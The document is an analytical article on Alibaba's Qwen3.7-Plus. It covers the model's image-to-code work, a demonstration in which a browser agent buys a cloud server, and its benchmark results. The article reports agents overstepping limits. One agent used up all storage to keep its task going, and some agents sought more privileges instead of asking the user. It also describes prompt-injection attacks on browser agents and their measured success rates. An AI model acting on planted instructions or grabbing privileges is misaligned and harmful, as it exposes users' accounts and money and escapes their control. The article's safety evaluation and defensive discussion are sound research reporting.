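Qwen3.7-Plus also turned pictures into smaller pieces of code. Alibaba Cloud's article describes SVG graphics made from images and videos, and complete interactive web pages made from design references. An SVG file describes a picture as text, so a language model can write one directly. For example, the line `<circle cx="50" cy="50" r="40" fill="red"/>` draws a red disc, which a designer can later recolour or enlarge without losing sharpness. A video can show what a still image cannot, such as whether a menu slides in from the side or fades into view.

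Lin, Zheng and colleagues built the VCode benchmark to test whether a model can turn an image into SVG code that keeps enough of the image's meaning for later reasoning. An SVG can resemble its source and still lose that meaning. For example, a clock with its hour and minute hands swapped looks mostly right but shows the wrong time.

Alibaba Cloud lists QwenVision2Code, an image-to-code test, among the benchmarks on which it says Plus leads. The article gives no score and does not explain the tasks or the grading, so readers can learn little from the claim. *Vision2Code* (2026) is a public image-to-code benchmark with a similar name, but there is no evidence that the two share any tasks.

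### Solving a visual puzzle with a program

Alibaba also had the model solve spot-the-difference puzzles, jigsaws and mazes by writing code. This can work better than answering by eye. Suppose two pictures of 1,000 by 800 pixels differ only in one coat button, 12 pixels wide and 12 high. The button covers 144 of 800,000 pixels, or 0.018 percent. A vision model usually converts an image into a limited number of tokens, and such a small change may barely affect them. A short Python program can compare every pixel:

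$$D(x,y) = |A(x,y) - B(x,y)|$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the brightness values of the two pictures at the same point, and $D$ is zero where they are equal. The program marks the places where $D$ is large, so the model only has to look at those and describe what changed.

The program has to align the two pictures before comparing them, because a shift of a single pixel makes nearly every outline show up as a difference. It should also ignore small values of $D$, because image compression changes many pixels slightly.

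To solve a maze, the model can use a program to convert the picture into a grid of walls and open squares. The program then finds every square one step from the entrance, then every square two steps away, and continues until it reaches the exit. This always yields a shortest route through the grid, whereas a model tracing the path by eye may cross a wall. But if the program records a thin wall as a gap when it converts the picture, its route may cross that wall too.

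The same pixel comparison also helps when copying apps. While rebuilding an Android pedometer for RecreationBench, GPT-6 Astra wrote a Python script to compare screenshots of the original and the copy. The comparison showed a summary card three pixels out of place and a misplaced label. After further work, the average colour error in that card fell from 1.319 to 0.113, on a scale from 0 to 255. The agent also entered step counts from 0 to 10,000 and varied the user's weight and gender, then corrected how the copy calculated and rounded energy use. The finished app passed all 85 programmatic tests and 34 of the 35 visual tests.

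## Buying and maintaining a cloud server through a browser

In another demonstration, the Qwen team asked Qwen3.7-Plus to buy and maintain a virtual server, which is a rented share of a physical machine in a data centre. This task costs money, whereas if the vocabulary app or the copy of Stocks has a fault, the agent can delete the program and try again.

The model worked through Qwen for Chrome, a browser extension that opens in a sidebar. With the user's permission, The Decoder reports, it switches into agent mode and operates the cloud console, the website where customers order and manage their servers. The reported task has these parts:

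1. The agent looks for the cheapest server available.
2. It chooses an image, the ready-made copy of an operating system from which the server starts.
3. It sets the storage.
4. It sets the security groups, the firewall rules that determine which computers can connect.
5. It buys the server.
6. In a follow-up task, it scales the server, which usually means giving it more or less computing power, and carries out maintenance.

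Alibaba Cloud also says the agent coped with changed prices and limited stock, but doesn't explain how. Both are difficult for an agent that works from screenshots, because either can change between the screenshot and the click. A careful agent rechecks the total on the order page. If the cheapest server has sold out, the agent also has to decide whether the user would accept the next one on the list or the same one in another country.

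### One permission or two

It is unclear whether the user had to approve the payment before the agent made it. The Decoder mentions permission only for entering agent mode. Alibaba Cloud's condensed article uses the phrase "without user intervention" at the end of a sentence about the purchase, the price changes and the later maintenance, so the phrase may apply to all three or only to the maintenance.

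The agent may therefore have bought the server with no approval beyond one click at the start. Or it may have stopped at the order page for a second approval that appears in neither account. If the server was billed hourly, there may have been no payment page, since providers usually charge for such servers after use.

When a user lets the model enter agent mode, nobody knows yet what it will buy. A second approval on the order page would let the user agree to the purchase after seeing the server, the region and the total.

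### Mistakes that outlast the task

Deleting an unwanted server stops future charges but does not refund past ones, and a customer who has paid for a year in advance may get only part of the money back. Maintaining a server is riskier than buying one because it may already hold data. Resizing usually requires a restart, which takes a website offline for a few minutes. Deleting the wrong disk can destroy the only copy of a customer database.

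An agent can make a less visible mistake with security groups. If it cannot connect to its new server, it might allow connections from the whole internet. The server would then work, but it would stay exposed until somebody reviewed the rules.

If the console is slow to respond and the agent presses the order button again, it may buy two servers. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* lists repeated actions among the recurring errors of the MAI-UI Team's agent. Targeted training raised that agent's success rate on a test set for this error from 72.9 to 82.4 percent.

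### The wrong server without an error message

"Cheapest" sounds like a precise instruction, but a cloud price depends on how long the server runs, where it stands and what the price includes. Suppose a shop owner in Berlin asks for the cheapest server with a 40-gigabyte disk to host the shop's website. The console shows three offers (the prices are invented):

| Offer | Region | Price shown | Disk | Cost for 20 hours | Cost for a month |
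|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Frankfurt | $0.008 an hour | $4 a month extra, charged by the hour | $0.27 | $9.84 |
| B | Frankfurt | $7.50 a month | included | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| C | Singapore | $6.00 a month | included | $6.00 | $6.00 |

A month has about 730 hours, so running offer A for $h$ hours costs, in dollars,

$$h \times \left(0.008 + \frac{4}{730}\right) \approx 0.0135\,h$$

Offer B is the right choice because the owner wants the site to stay up and the server to be close to customers in Germany. Offer A is cheaper only for the first 556 hours, or about 23 days, so it would be the best choice for a weekend experiment.

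The agent sorts the list by the price shown, which puts A first at less than a cent. It selects the image, adds the disk, places the order, waits until the console displays "Running" and marks the task a success. Every click hit its intended target and no error message appeared, but the owner will pay 31 percent more than necessary each month.

An agent that compared monthly totals but ignored the region would buy C. The website would still work, but it would load more slowly for visitors in Germany, and moving it later would require setting up a new server and copying the data. In both cases, the finished order would pass a check against the agent's own idea of "cheapest". The agent could have avoided both mistakes by asking how long the server would run and where the visitors were.

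The MAI-UI Team also lists errors in sorting and ranking, including ranking by several attributes. On a test set for these errors, its agent's success rate rose from 76.6 percent before targeted training to 80.4 percent afterwards.

### The console or the programming interface

Cloud providers generally also sell servers through an application programming interface (API), which accepts structured requests from programs. An engineer would normally use the API for this task.

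The console covers nearly everything a customer can do, including promotions and identity checks that an API may leave out. An agent that can read one provider's console can also try another's without new software. The API is faster because finding, configuring and ordering a server takes only a handful of requests, while each menu in the console may need its own screenshot and call to the model.

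An API order is also easier to check. The request lists the server type, region and disk size as text, so a simple program can compare them with the user's limits before sending it. The reply normally includes an identifier that the program can use to look up the new server later. In the console, a checker has to extract the same details from the page. An agent can also buy the server in the console and then read the result through the API.

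The API does not clarify what "cheapest" means, though, and a request for offer A would be valid. It also makes some mistakes bigger, because a faulty script can order fifty servers faster than a browser agent can order one.

### Confirmation, takeover and limits

Of Alibaba's own agents, Qwen-UI-Agent has the best-documented safeguards. But it is a different model from Qwen3.7-Plus, and Alibaba launched it in August, more than two months after the server demonstration, so its rules are not evidence of how Qwen for Chrome behaved in June.

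*阿里发布Qwen-UI-Agent，移动端基准超越GPT 5.6与Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), a launch report by the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技), describes two rules for when Qwen-UI-Agent stops. The agent refuses illegal or high-risk requests and ends the task. When it reaches a payment, a deletion of data or a privacy authorisation, it stops and explains the situation to the user.

For the second kind of stop, the model can ask for confirmation with `ask_user`. On real phones, the MAI-UI Team also supports user takeover, where a person handles a step such as a login, a payment or a test meant to block automated programs. The agent then continues from whatever the screen shows. If the agent asked for confirmation of the server purchase, the user would approve the order and the agent would click the button, while in a takeover the user would click it.

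The team built some of this caution into the training. In one stage, it scores each action with the formula

$$R_t = F_t\left(w_{\text{type}}C_t + w_{\text{arg}}C_tQ_t - \lambda_{\text{sens}}S_t - \lambda_{\text{rep}}L_t\right)$$

- $R_t$ is the reward for the action at step $t$.
- $F_t$ is 1 if the output has a valid format and 0 if it does not.
- $C_t$ measures whether the model chose the right type of action.
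- $Q_t$ measures the quality of the details, such as the position of a click.
- $S_t$ is a penalty for incorrect sensitive actions, and $L_t$ one for repetition.
- The $w$ and $\lambda$ terms are weights that set how much each part counts.

A model that clicks "Pay" when it should have asked gets no credit for the type of action. If the click counts as sensitive, the model also gets the penalty.

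Training of this kind makes the agent less likely to skip a confirmation, but it could still do so. `ask_user` belongs to a group of rare actions that made up 19.9 percent of the original data, and the MAI-UI Team found that the model sometimes chose a common action, such as a click, in place of a rare one. Training raised the average reward for the rare actions from 71.5 to 77.9 percent, compared with 92.3 percent for the frequent ones. The group also includes harmless actions such as long presses, so these figures don't measure how often the agent would pay without asking. The team lists more systematic safety evaluation as future work.

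A limited account reduces the damage when the model makes the wrong choice. The shop owner could give the agent a separate account with $20 of prepaid credit, permission to create small servers in Frankfurt and no permission to delete disks. The agent could still pick offer A, but it could not buy C or run up a large bill. To catch A, the owner would have to read a confirmation message showing the expected monthly total, and people soon stop reading such messages if they have to approve every click.

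### How often agents cause unwanted side effects

A success rate, such as Plus's 59.0 percent on the WebArena website tasks, does not show how much damage an agent did in the tasks it completed. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) measured this for desktop work. They took 40 ordinary tasks their agent could already complete and made 45 versions with an added hazard, such as an extra file that a careless shortcut would overwrite. The user's instruction stayed the same, and each version still had a safe solution.

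The agent completed every task, 62.2 percent of them safely and 37.8 percent unsafely, so a conventional test that checked only for completion would have given it a perfect score. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then tried adding guardrails, second models that review each action before the harness executes it. The best one lowered the unsafe share to 33.3 percent, or from 17 tasks to 15, and left the number of safe completions unchanged. It had correctly classified 79.9 percent of 324 single actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe, so that accuracy was a poor guide to how well it protected whole tasks.

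These figures describe one agent on deliberately hazardous tasks, and ordinary work would contain fewer hazards. With only 45 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for the unsafe share is wide, from about 25 to 52 percent. Still, several of the hazards, including unnecessarily broad permission changes, closely resemble ones that could arise in the server task.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, checked a subset of its tasks for side effects and found harmful ones in runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One agent used up all the remaining storage to keep its task going, at the risk of crashing the system. When stuck, both models tended to seek more privileges instead of asking the user. An agent with full access to a cloud account would have many more privileges to try.

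A harm may also not be visible on any single screen. *SEAM* (2026) tests this with 150 rules about everyday hazards such as allergies and drug interactions. Each screen looks harmless, and the agent can recognize the danger only by combining facts from two of them. Each task also has a harmless version, which helps to distinguish failing to notice the danger from operating the software poorly in general. Buying a server can pose the same problem, with the price on one page and the extra charge for storage on another.

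### Instructions planted in web pages

Someone can plant instructions in a web page that a browser agent then follows as if they came from the user, which researchers call prompt injection. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) reports that the security team at Brave, a browser maker, showed that Perplexity's Comet browser could be made to take sensitive actions on other sites when the user had only asked for a summary of a page.

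*BrowseSafe++* (2026) measures the risk for seven agents on 1,024 tasks. The researchers first tried a fixed planted text for each task, then revised it in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts in all. An attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. Some attacks aimed only to change the agent's answer, while others required it to change something in an application, which is the greater danger in a cloud account. The results for four of the agents were:

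| Agent's model | Fixed text | Revised text, all goals | Revised text, changes to an application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

More attempts alone would not explain the large increase. If GPT-5.5 had faced 64 independent attempts with a success rate of 0.49 percent each, at least one would have worked in about 27 percent of tasks, well below the measured 65 percent. The percentages overstate the risk of an ordinary visit to a website, since most pages contain no attack and few attackers can watch an agent respond 64 times. They better reflect the risk from a determined attacker who can test texts on the same model in advance.

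Qwen3.7-Plus was not among the seven agents, and their results for attacks that change an application ranged from 8 to 91 percent, which gives little basis for guessing its rate. The server task offers fewer openings for such attacks than open browsing because the provider writes most of the console's text. An agent loses that protection when it leaves the console to compare prices or read a forum post about an error. An agent running in a browser extension may do this while the user is still logged in to the cloud account.

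Filters that look for planted instructions lower the risk, but *Building Browser Agents* argues that even a very small failure rate is unacceptable when an agent can use someone's email or bank account. OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully solved" when it announced a Lockdown Mode for its Atlas browser, as quoted in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026).

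## The benchmark scores Alibaba published with the release

Each of Alibaba's demonstrations shows one project that the company chose. A benchmark score is better evidence of how often a model succeeds, because it covers many tasks with fixed rules and includes the failures. Alibaba published results for Qwen3.7-Plus on about forty benchmarks, from competition mathematics to driving scenes. The four closest to the demonstrations are ScreenSpot-Pro, AndroidWorld, OSWorld-Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0.

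The table below gives scores that Digital Applied copied from the launch post, with the rivals it names for each test. All scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.7-Plus | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 79.0 | Qwen3.6-Plus 68.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.1, GPT-5.4 67.4, Claude Opus 4.6 49.5 |
| AndroidWorld | 81.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro 70.7 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 73.3 | GPT-5.4 75.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 70.3 | DeepSeek V4-Pro 67.9 |
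| MRCR-v2 (128k) | 91.7 | Qwen3.6-Plus 85.9, Claude Opus 4.6 84.0, DeepSeek V4-Pro 74.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90.3 | Claude Opus 4.6 91.3, DeepSeek V4-Pro 90.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 80.8, DeepSeek V4-Pro 80.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 57.6 | Qwen3.7-Max 60.6, Kimi K2.6 59.5, Claude Opus 4.6 57.3 |

MRCR tests whether a model can find particular passages in a very long text, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. The two SWE-bench tests have a model fix bugs in real software projects.

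Plus did best at finding things on a screen and operating a phone. It was weaker at repairing software, trailing Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro by about three points on SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder reports that Plus led on long-horizon planning but fell behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on harder scientific tests such as MedXpertQA-MM, which combines medical questions with images.

Alibaba Cloud's condensed article lists OSWorld-Verified among the tests on which Plus leads. The launch table contradicts this, since GPT-5.4 scored 1.7 points more.

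### What the four tests measure

In ScreenSpot-Pro, the model receives a screenshot of a professional program, such as an image editor or an engineering tool, and a short instruction that refers to one element. It answers with a point, which is correct if it lies inside the rectangle that annotators drew around the element. The score is the share of correct answers. Nothing happens on the screen after the answer, so the test measures only grounding and involves no planning or chance to correct a miss.

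AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 Android apps, such as adding a contact or deleting an expense. The agent carries out each task from start to finish on an emulated phone. When it stops, a program checks the phone's state, for instance by reading the contacts database. Names, dates and amounts change between runs, so memorising a sequence of taps is of little use. The published scores of 81.0 percent for Plus and 70.7 percent for Gemini match 94 and 82 completed tasks, a difference of 12.

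OSWorld-Verified does the same for a desktop computer. gentic.news' *Qwen3-VL-235B* describes it as 369 tasks on a live Ubuntu machine, involving files, spreadsheets, creative programs and settings. The "Verified" version dates from July 2025, when the maintainers fixed more than 300 faults in the original tasks. After each attempt, a script checks the result, for example by opening the spreadsheet the agent was supposed to save. An agent that enters the right numbers but doesn't save the file gets no credit, even if it reports success.

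Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives the agent an isolated Linux system and a task, such as compiling an old program or repairing a server. The agent works entirely by typing commands, with no graphical screen, and automated tests then check the state of the system. Alibaba must have averaged several runs to get 70.3 percent, because no whole number of the benchmark's 89 tasks gives that score. Five runs would fit, with 313 successes in 445 attempts.

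None of the four tests measures a hybrid agent. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results workbook, lists Plus among models that had no separate channel for running code, so its 73.3 percent came from operating the GUI. Terminal-Bench tests only commands. A model could do well on both and still choose badly between a click and a command, or fail to notice that a command had changed the window it was about to click. The vocabulary app depended on combining clicks and commands.

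### From one click to ten

Professional programs make grounding hard because they fill large screens with small icons. Consider an icon of 24 by 24 pixels on a screen of 3840 by 2160:

$$\frac{24 \times 24}{3840 \times 2160} = \frac{576}{8{,}294{,}400} \approx 0.007\%$$

A random click would hit the icon once in 14,400 attempts. A click aimed at the centre still hits if it is off by no more than 12 pixels horizontally or vertically, about 0.3 percent of the screen's width. If the harness shrinks the screenshot to 1280 by 720 before sending it, the icon is only 8 pixels wide in the image the model receives, and an error of 4 pixels is enough to miss.

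A ScreenSpot-Pro score of 79.0 means that the model misses about one target in five. Suppose a task needs ten clicks, each succeeds independently with that probability, and a single miss ruins the task. The chance of completing it is

$$0.79^{10} \approx 0.09$$

or about 9 percent. The same calculation gives GPT-5.4 about 2 percent.

Real agents do much better than this. Plus completed 73.3 percent of the OSWorld-Verified tasks, and under these assumptions a success rate that high would require tasks of only 1.3 clicks on average. One reason is that ordinary programs have larger buttons than the ones in ScreenSpot-Pro, and an agent can often press a keyboard shortcut instead. The agent can also recover, since the next screenshot may show that nothing happened. If it notices every miss, no miss does any harm, and it gets one more independent attempt at each click, the chance of completing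 ten clicks rises to

$$\left(1 - 0.21^2\right)^{10} \approx 0.64$$

With two more attempts at each click, it is about 91 percent.

In other ways the calculation overstates the chance of success. A model that has mistaken the "crop" icon for "resize" will probably click the wrong icon again, so a second attempt is rarely independent of the first. Some misses also do damage, as when a click meant for "Archive" lands on "Delete". And an agent can hit all ten targets and still fail because it chose the wrong ones, as the agent in the server example did when it bought the wrong offer without misplacing a click.

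The launch scores suggest that operating software takes more than accurate grounding. GPT-5.4 scored 11.6 points below Plus on ScreenSpot-Pro but slightly above it on OSWorld-Verified. Alibaba's later *Qwen-UI-Agent*, according to its technical report, scored 81.5 on ScreenSpot-Pro, 2.5 points above Plus, and 79.5 on OSWorld-Verified, 6.2 points above Plus. Most of the OSWorld-Verified improvement probably came from something other than more accurate pointing.

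### Where Plus failed on the desktop

*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the OSWorld-Verified results by application group. Its figures for Plus and two models with similar totals come from the official leaderboard.

| Group | Applications | Qwen3.7-Plus | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Calc, Impress, Writer | 82.9 | 80.0 | 75.2 |
| Operating system | Ubuntu itself | 79.2 | 79.2 | 91.7 |
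| Daily | Chrome, Thunderbird, VLC | 74.0 | 77.1 | 76.8 |
| Professional | GIMP, VS Code | 73.5 | 81.6 | 70.8 |
| Multi-application | several in one task | 59.2 | 55.0 | 60.2 |
| All tasks | | 73.3 | 73.1 | 72.1 |

Plus was best with spreadsheets, slides and text documents, and clearly worst at tasks that involve several programs, such as copying figures from an email into a spreadsheet. OSWorld has 101 such tasks, a little over a quarter of the total, and they accounted for about 40 percent of Plus's failures. Its success rate on the other tasks was about 78 percent.

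The other two models show the same drop, so it isn't specific to Plus. Part of the drop may come from longer tasks, which leave more chances for error. But moving information between programs also causes errors. Wu and colleagues examined 83 failed attempts by an older and smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, running in their own harness. In the multi-application tasks, they found more cases where the agent picked the wrong information or lost some of it between programs. In Calc, Writer and the image editor GIMP, more of the failures came from carrying out the actions.

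The vocabulary and Stocks projects resemble the multi-application group more than the other groups, because an agent has to move between its code, a compiler and the running app. The resemblance is limited, since the agents could do much of the work with commands.

Small differences in the other rows mean little. The operating-system group has only 24 tasks, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's 12.5-point lead over Plus is a difference of three tasks. Kimi K2.6's lead in the professional group is a difference of four tasks.

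### The choice of rivals

The Decoder names GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the Western models in Alibaba's comparison. At least two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, existed by the release, but neither appears in published accounts of the table. Digital Applied's launch article mentions GPT-5.5, and Yutori lists an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 with a date of 21 May, more than a week before the release. A lead over GPT-5.4 therefore did not establish a lead over the models OpenAI was selling in June. Alibaba may have prepared the comparison early, since Digital Applied also found an internal date of 21 May on the launch post.

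In the official OSWorld-Verified results, Plus's entry is dated 25 May. Among single models with no extra tools, only one earlier entry scored higher. Holo3-35B-A3B, a small model that the AI firm H Company had specialised for this kind of work, scored 80.4 percent in April, seven points more than Alibaba's general model. Judging by its name, Holo3 has 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. MiniMax M3 scored 75.2 percent on 8 June, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0 percent by August.

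On AndroidWorld, too, Plus's lead was over one chosen rival, Gemini. In 2025, an agent that combined several models and read the accessibility tree scored 91.4 percent. That agent had more information than a screenshot provides, so the two scores aren't fairly comparable, but its result shows that scores above 81 percent were possible.

### Whether the settings matched

A comparison between models is fair only if they had similar harnesses, time limits and reasoning settings. In the official OSWorld results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9 percent with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1 percent with 50 and 62.9 percent with 100. Kimi K2.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus all had 100 steps, so their scores are reasonably comparable. GPT-5.4 has no entry among the single models in Yutori's copy of the results, so Alibaba probably took that model's score of 75.0 from another source, possibly OpenAI,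 and the settings may have differed.

Plus's score also comes from one run. Across two runs of H Company's Holo3 on the benchmark, the standard deviation was 2.2 points, more than the gap between Plus and GPT-5.4. The 0.2-point gap between Plus and Kimi K2.6 is smaller than the contribution of a single task to the score.

Reasoning settings also differed. According to Digital Applied, Alibaba turned off thinking mode for Plus on ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld. The model names in the table suggest that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ran at their highest reasoning levels ("xhigh" and "Max"), at least on some tests. If so, Plus came within two points of GPT-5.4 on desktop tasks without writing out its reasoning first, which would be a good result for a cheap model. But Alibaba could also have tried both modes and published the better score, and more reasoning does not necessarily help a model locate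 an icon.

Opus 4.6's score of 49.5 on ScreenSpot-Pro is the most suspicious in the table. It is nearly 18 points below the next rival's, although Opus is competitive or better on most of the other tests. Opus may be poor at locating small icons, or the test harness may have mishandled the screenshots or coordinates.

Digital Applied says Plus ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Terminus, a harness made for the benchmark. Alibaba Cloud's post on Qwen3.7-Max specifies a harness, a time limit and five runs for this test, but those notes apply to Max. The time limit matters because a slow model can fail a task it would have finished with more time. Plus's 2.4-point lead over DeepSeek V4-Pro amounts to about two tasks out of 89, so a small difference in the time limit could reverse it.

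The comparison with Qwen3.6-Plus is probably the most reliable, because Alibaba made both models and had reason to test them the same way. Qwen3.7-Plus missed 21.0 percent of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, down about a third from 31.8 percent for Qwen3.6-Plus. This is good evidence that Alibaba improved the skill that the browser and desktop demonstrations depend on most directly, even if the exact lead over Western models is uncertain.

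### Fifth place on Vision Arena

Alibaba Cloud also announced that Qwen3.7-Plus "ranks fifth globally on Vision Arena". Vision Arena is a website where people submit a picture with a question, compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The operator, Arena, converts the votes into ratings. If two models have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of votes for model A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

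so a model rated 50 points above another should win about 57 percent of their comparisons. Several places in the ranking can separate models that users would hardly tell apart.

Arena described the result differently in a post that Alibaba Cloud shared on 19 May, writing that the preview version of Qwen3.7-Plus ranked 16th overall and made Alibaba the fifth-placed laboratory. Both ranks can be true because laboratories are ranked only by their best model, and the 15 models above the preview came from four laboratories.

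Someone at Alibaba most likely reported the company's rank as the model's. The condensed developer article places the model in the global top five and first in China, which also fits the ranking of laboratories if the four above Alibaba were all foreign. There is no record of the released version climbing from 16th to fifth in the two weeks after Arena's post, though it could have. Digital Applied still listed it as 16th for vision at the launch, along with about 15th for text and 12th for coding. The evidence supports a rank of 16th for the preview and fifth among laboratories for Alibaba.

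Both ranks have little to do with the demonstrations. Voters judge answers to questions about pictures, and a model that describes a cloud console well can still click the wrong button in it.

### An independent index

Digital Applied reports that Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests and combines them into an Intelligence Index, ranked Plus 53rd of 164 models at launch and called it "well above average". That is respectable for a cheap model, but it is well short of the frontier and lower than Alibaba's best screen scores would lead readers to expect.

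A later comparison, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh) vs. Qwen3.7 Plus*, gives Plus 26 points on version 4.3 of the index and GPT-5.6 Sol 44. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so Alibaba could not have included it in June. The individual results are more informative than the totals:

| Test | Type of work | Qwen3.7-Plus | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR v1.1 | reasoning over long documents | 73% | 82% |
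| SciCode | scientific programming | 46% | 57% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | very difficult expert questions | 36% | 47% |
| AutomationBench-AA | workflows in online business software | 17% | 55% |
| Terminal-Bench v4.0 | command-line tasks | 1% | 25% |

Plus was about ten points behind on long documents, scientific code and expert questions. The gap was far larger relative to the scores on the two agent tests, even though Alibaba sells Plus mainly as the core of agents. Plus completed fewer than a third as many of the business workflows and almost none of the terminal tasks.

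Plus's 1 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is compatible with the 70.3 percent that Alibaba reported on version 2.0, because the two versions are different tests and GPT-5.6 Sol completed only a quarter of the newer one. But Plus's command-line performance did fall sharply as the tasks got harder. The index may also undervalue the model's best skill because, judging by their descriptions, none of its ten tests measures clicking on a screen. A customer who mainly wants an agent to fill in forms would learn more from OSWorld-Verified.

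Artificial Analysis also found that Plus was more than eleven times cheaper per token than GPT-5.6 Sol, at about $0.27 per million compared with $3.08 for a typical mix of input, output and cached tokens. Per task, it was only about 3.6 times cheaper, at $0.33 compared with $1.18, partly because Plus generated about 36,000 tokens per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 20,000. The extra tokens also added time. Plus took a little over ten minutes to generate the output for an average task, about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol.

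## Later tests on real phones, websites and long desktop tasks

Alibaba's launch scores for phone and desktop use came from short tasks in environments that reset to the same state before every attempt. Later in 2026, researchers tested Qwen3.7-Plus on harder tasks. It completed 73 percent in one test on live phones, 59 percent in a test on websites, and 3 percent in a test of desktop work that typically takes a skilled person more than an hour and a half.

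### Phones and websites

The phone and web scores, given as percentages of tasks completed, come from the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, in which Alibaba's MAI-UI Team promotes its own model and compares it with Plus as a rival. The main version of Qwen-UI-Agent has 27 billion parameters and specialises in operating phones, computers and browsers.

| Test | Environment | Qwen3.7-Plus | Qwen-UI-Agent | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
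|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileWorld | simulated phone | 62.3 | 82.1 | 67.5 | 58.1 |
| MobileWorld-Real | live phones | 72.7 | 92.2 | 84.7 | 86.2 |
| AndroidDaily | live phones | 79.8 | 97.5 | 93.0 | 93.8 |
| WebArena | websites set up for testing | 59.0 | 73.6 | 71.9 | 65.3 |

The MAI-UI Team ran Plus itself on WebArena and MobileWorld-Real, and evidently on AndroidDaily too, because it later reviewed Plus's failed attempts there. It does not state where Plus's MobileWorld score came from. The team's own agent, Qwen-UI-Agent, had some advantages. The team created MobileWorld-Real, and several of its members had helped build MobileWorld. It also trained the agent on the same fleet of phones it used for the test, though on different tasks. The comparison between Plus and Gemini is easier to trust because the team was promoting neither model.

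Plus beat Gemini by 4.2 points on MobileWorld, and in Alibaba's launch table it led by ten points on AndroidWorld, another test on a simulated phone. On real phones, it trailed Gemini by about 14 points. The tasks also differed, so the change from simulated to real phones may not fully explain the reversal.

The team found wrong reference answers and faulty scoring scripts in WebArena and corrected them before running the models. In the original WebArena study, people completed 78.2 percent of the tasks, 19 points more than Plus completed on the corrected version. The gap is approximate because the human figure predates the corrections.

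### What live phones add

MobileWorld-Real, from the MAI-UI Team, tests agents on live phones that run real Chinese apps with real accounts. People wrote its 409 tasks, which span 104 apps, from everyday needs such as shopping, navigation and posting on social media. A simulated phone starts every attempt with the same data and shows no surprise advertisements, while the content on these live phones changes from day to day. As the agent works, an advertisement may cover the screen, a login may expire, or the app may show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs. The agent can ask the user to take over for a login or a CAPTCHA. The team left out tasks that depend on a particular past order or bank card because it could not reliably restore those conditions for the next run.

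The team also reviewed every failed attempt by Plus on the two live-phone tests and assigned each a main cause.

| Cause | Share of failures | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Misread page | 24.7% | takes the grey hint in a search field for typed text and keeps trying to delete it |
| Function not found | 19.5% | goes back to the same few pages near the start of the app |
| Pop-ups and similar interruptions | 18.2% | follows an advertisement, or keeps retrying a blocked page |
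| Repeated actions | 14.3% | taps again although nothing happened the last time |
| Sliders, scroll wheels, date pickers | 9.1% | swipes past the right value in both directions |
| Lost progress | 6.5% | forgets a finished part and does it again |
| Other | 7.7% | stops too early, for example |

Interruptions, the most obvious difference from a simulator, account for less than a fifth of the failures. Plus more often misread an ordinary page or failed to find a function. The team attributes the failures to a lack of practice on physical devices. This is plausible, but the team believes most other models lack such practice too, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini and Opus still scored 12 to 14 points more than Plus on MobileWorld-Real. Several of these faults could also occur in a live cloud console like the one where Plus bought a server.

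### Grading by a jury of AI models

AndroidWorld's scripts can check the stored data of its apps, but commercial apps don't give outside programs that access, so the MAI-UI Team used AI models to grade the attempts on MobileWorld-Real. Five judges each received the instruction and the full trajectory, with a screenshot for every action. Each judge labelled the attempt a success, a failure by the agent, or an environment error such as a network fault, and the majority label became the result.

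To validate this jury, the team compared its labels with those of human experts. The team removed two trajectories that the experts had marked as unclear. The labels matched on 618 of the remaining 666, or 92.8 percent.

| Jury's label | Experts: success | Experts: agent failure | Experts: environment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 455 | 17 | 1 |
| Agent failure | 15 | 144 | 9 |
| Environment error | 1 | 5 | 19 |

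The jury's mistakes nearly cancel out overall. Excluding environment errors, as the team does, the jury's labels give 473 successes in 641 attempts (73.8 percent) and the experts' labels give 471 in 637 (73.9 percent). The 7 percent disagreement rate therefore doesn't make Plus's score uncertain by seven points. But the team doesn't break the comparison down by agent, and the jury could have been too generous to one agent and too strict with another. The team also doesn't say whether the five judges were different models. Five copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, so voting would correct few of them.

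Excluding environment errors matters more. The experts found 29, and counting them as failures would lower the success rate in this sample from 73.9 to 70.7 percent. The exclusion is reasonable for comparing models, but an error such as an expired login can still prevent a user from placing an order.

### Desktop tasks that take people hours

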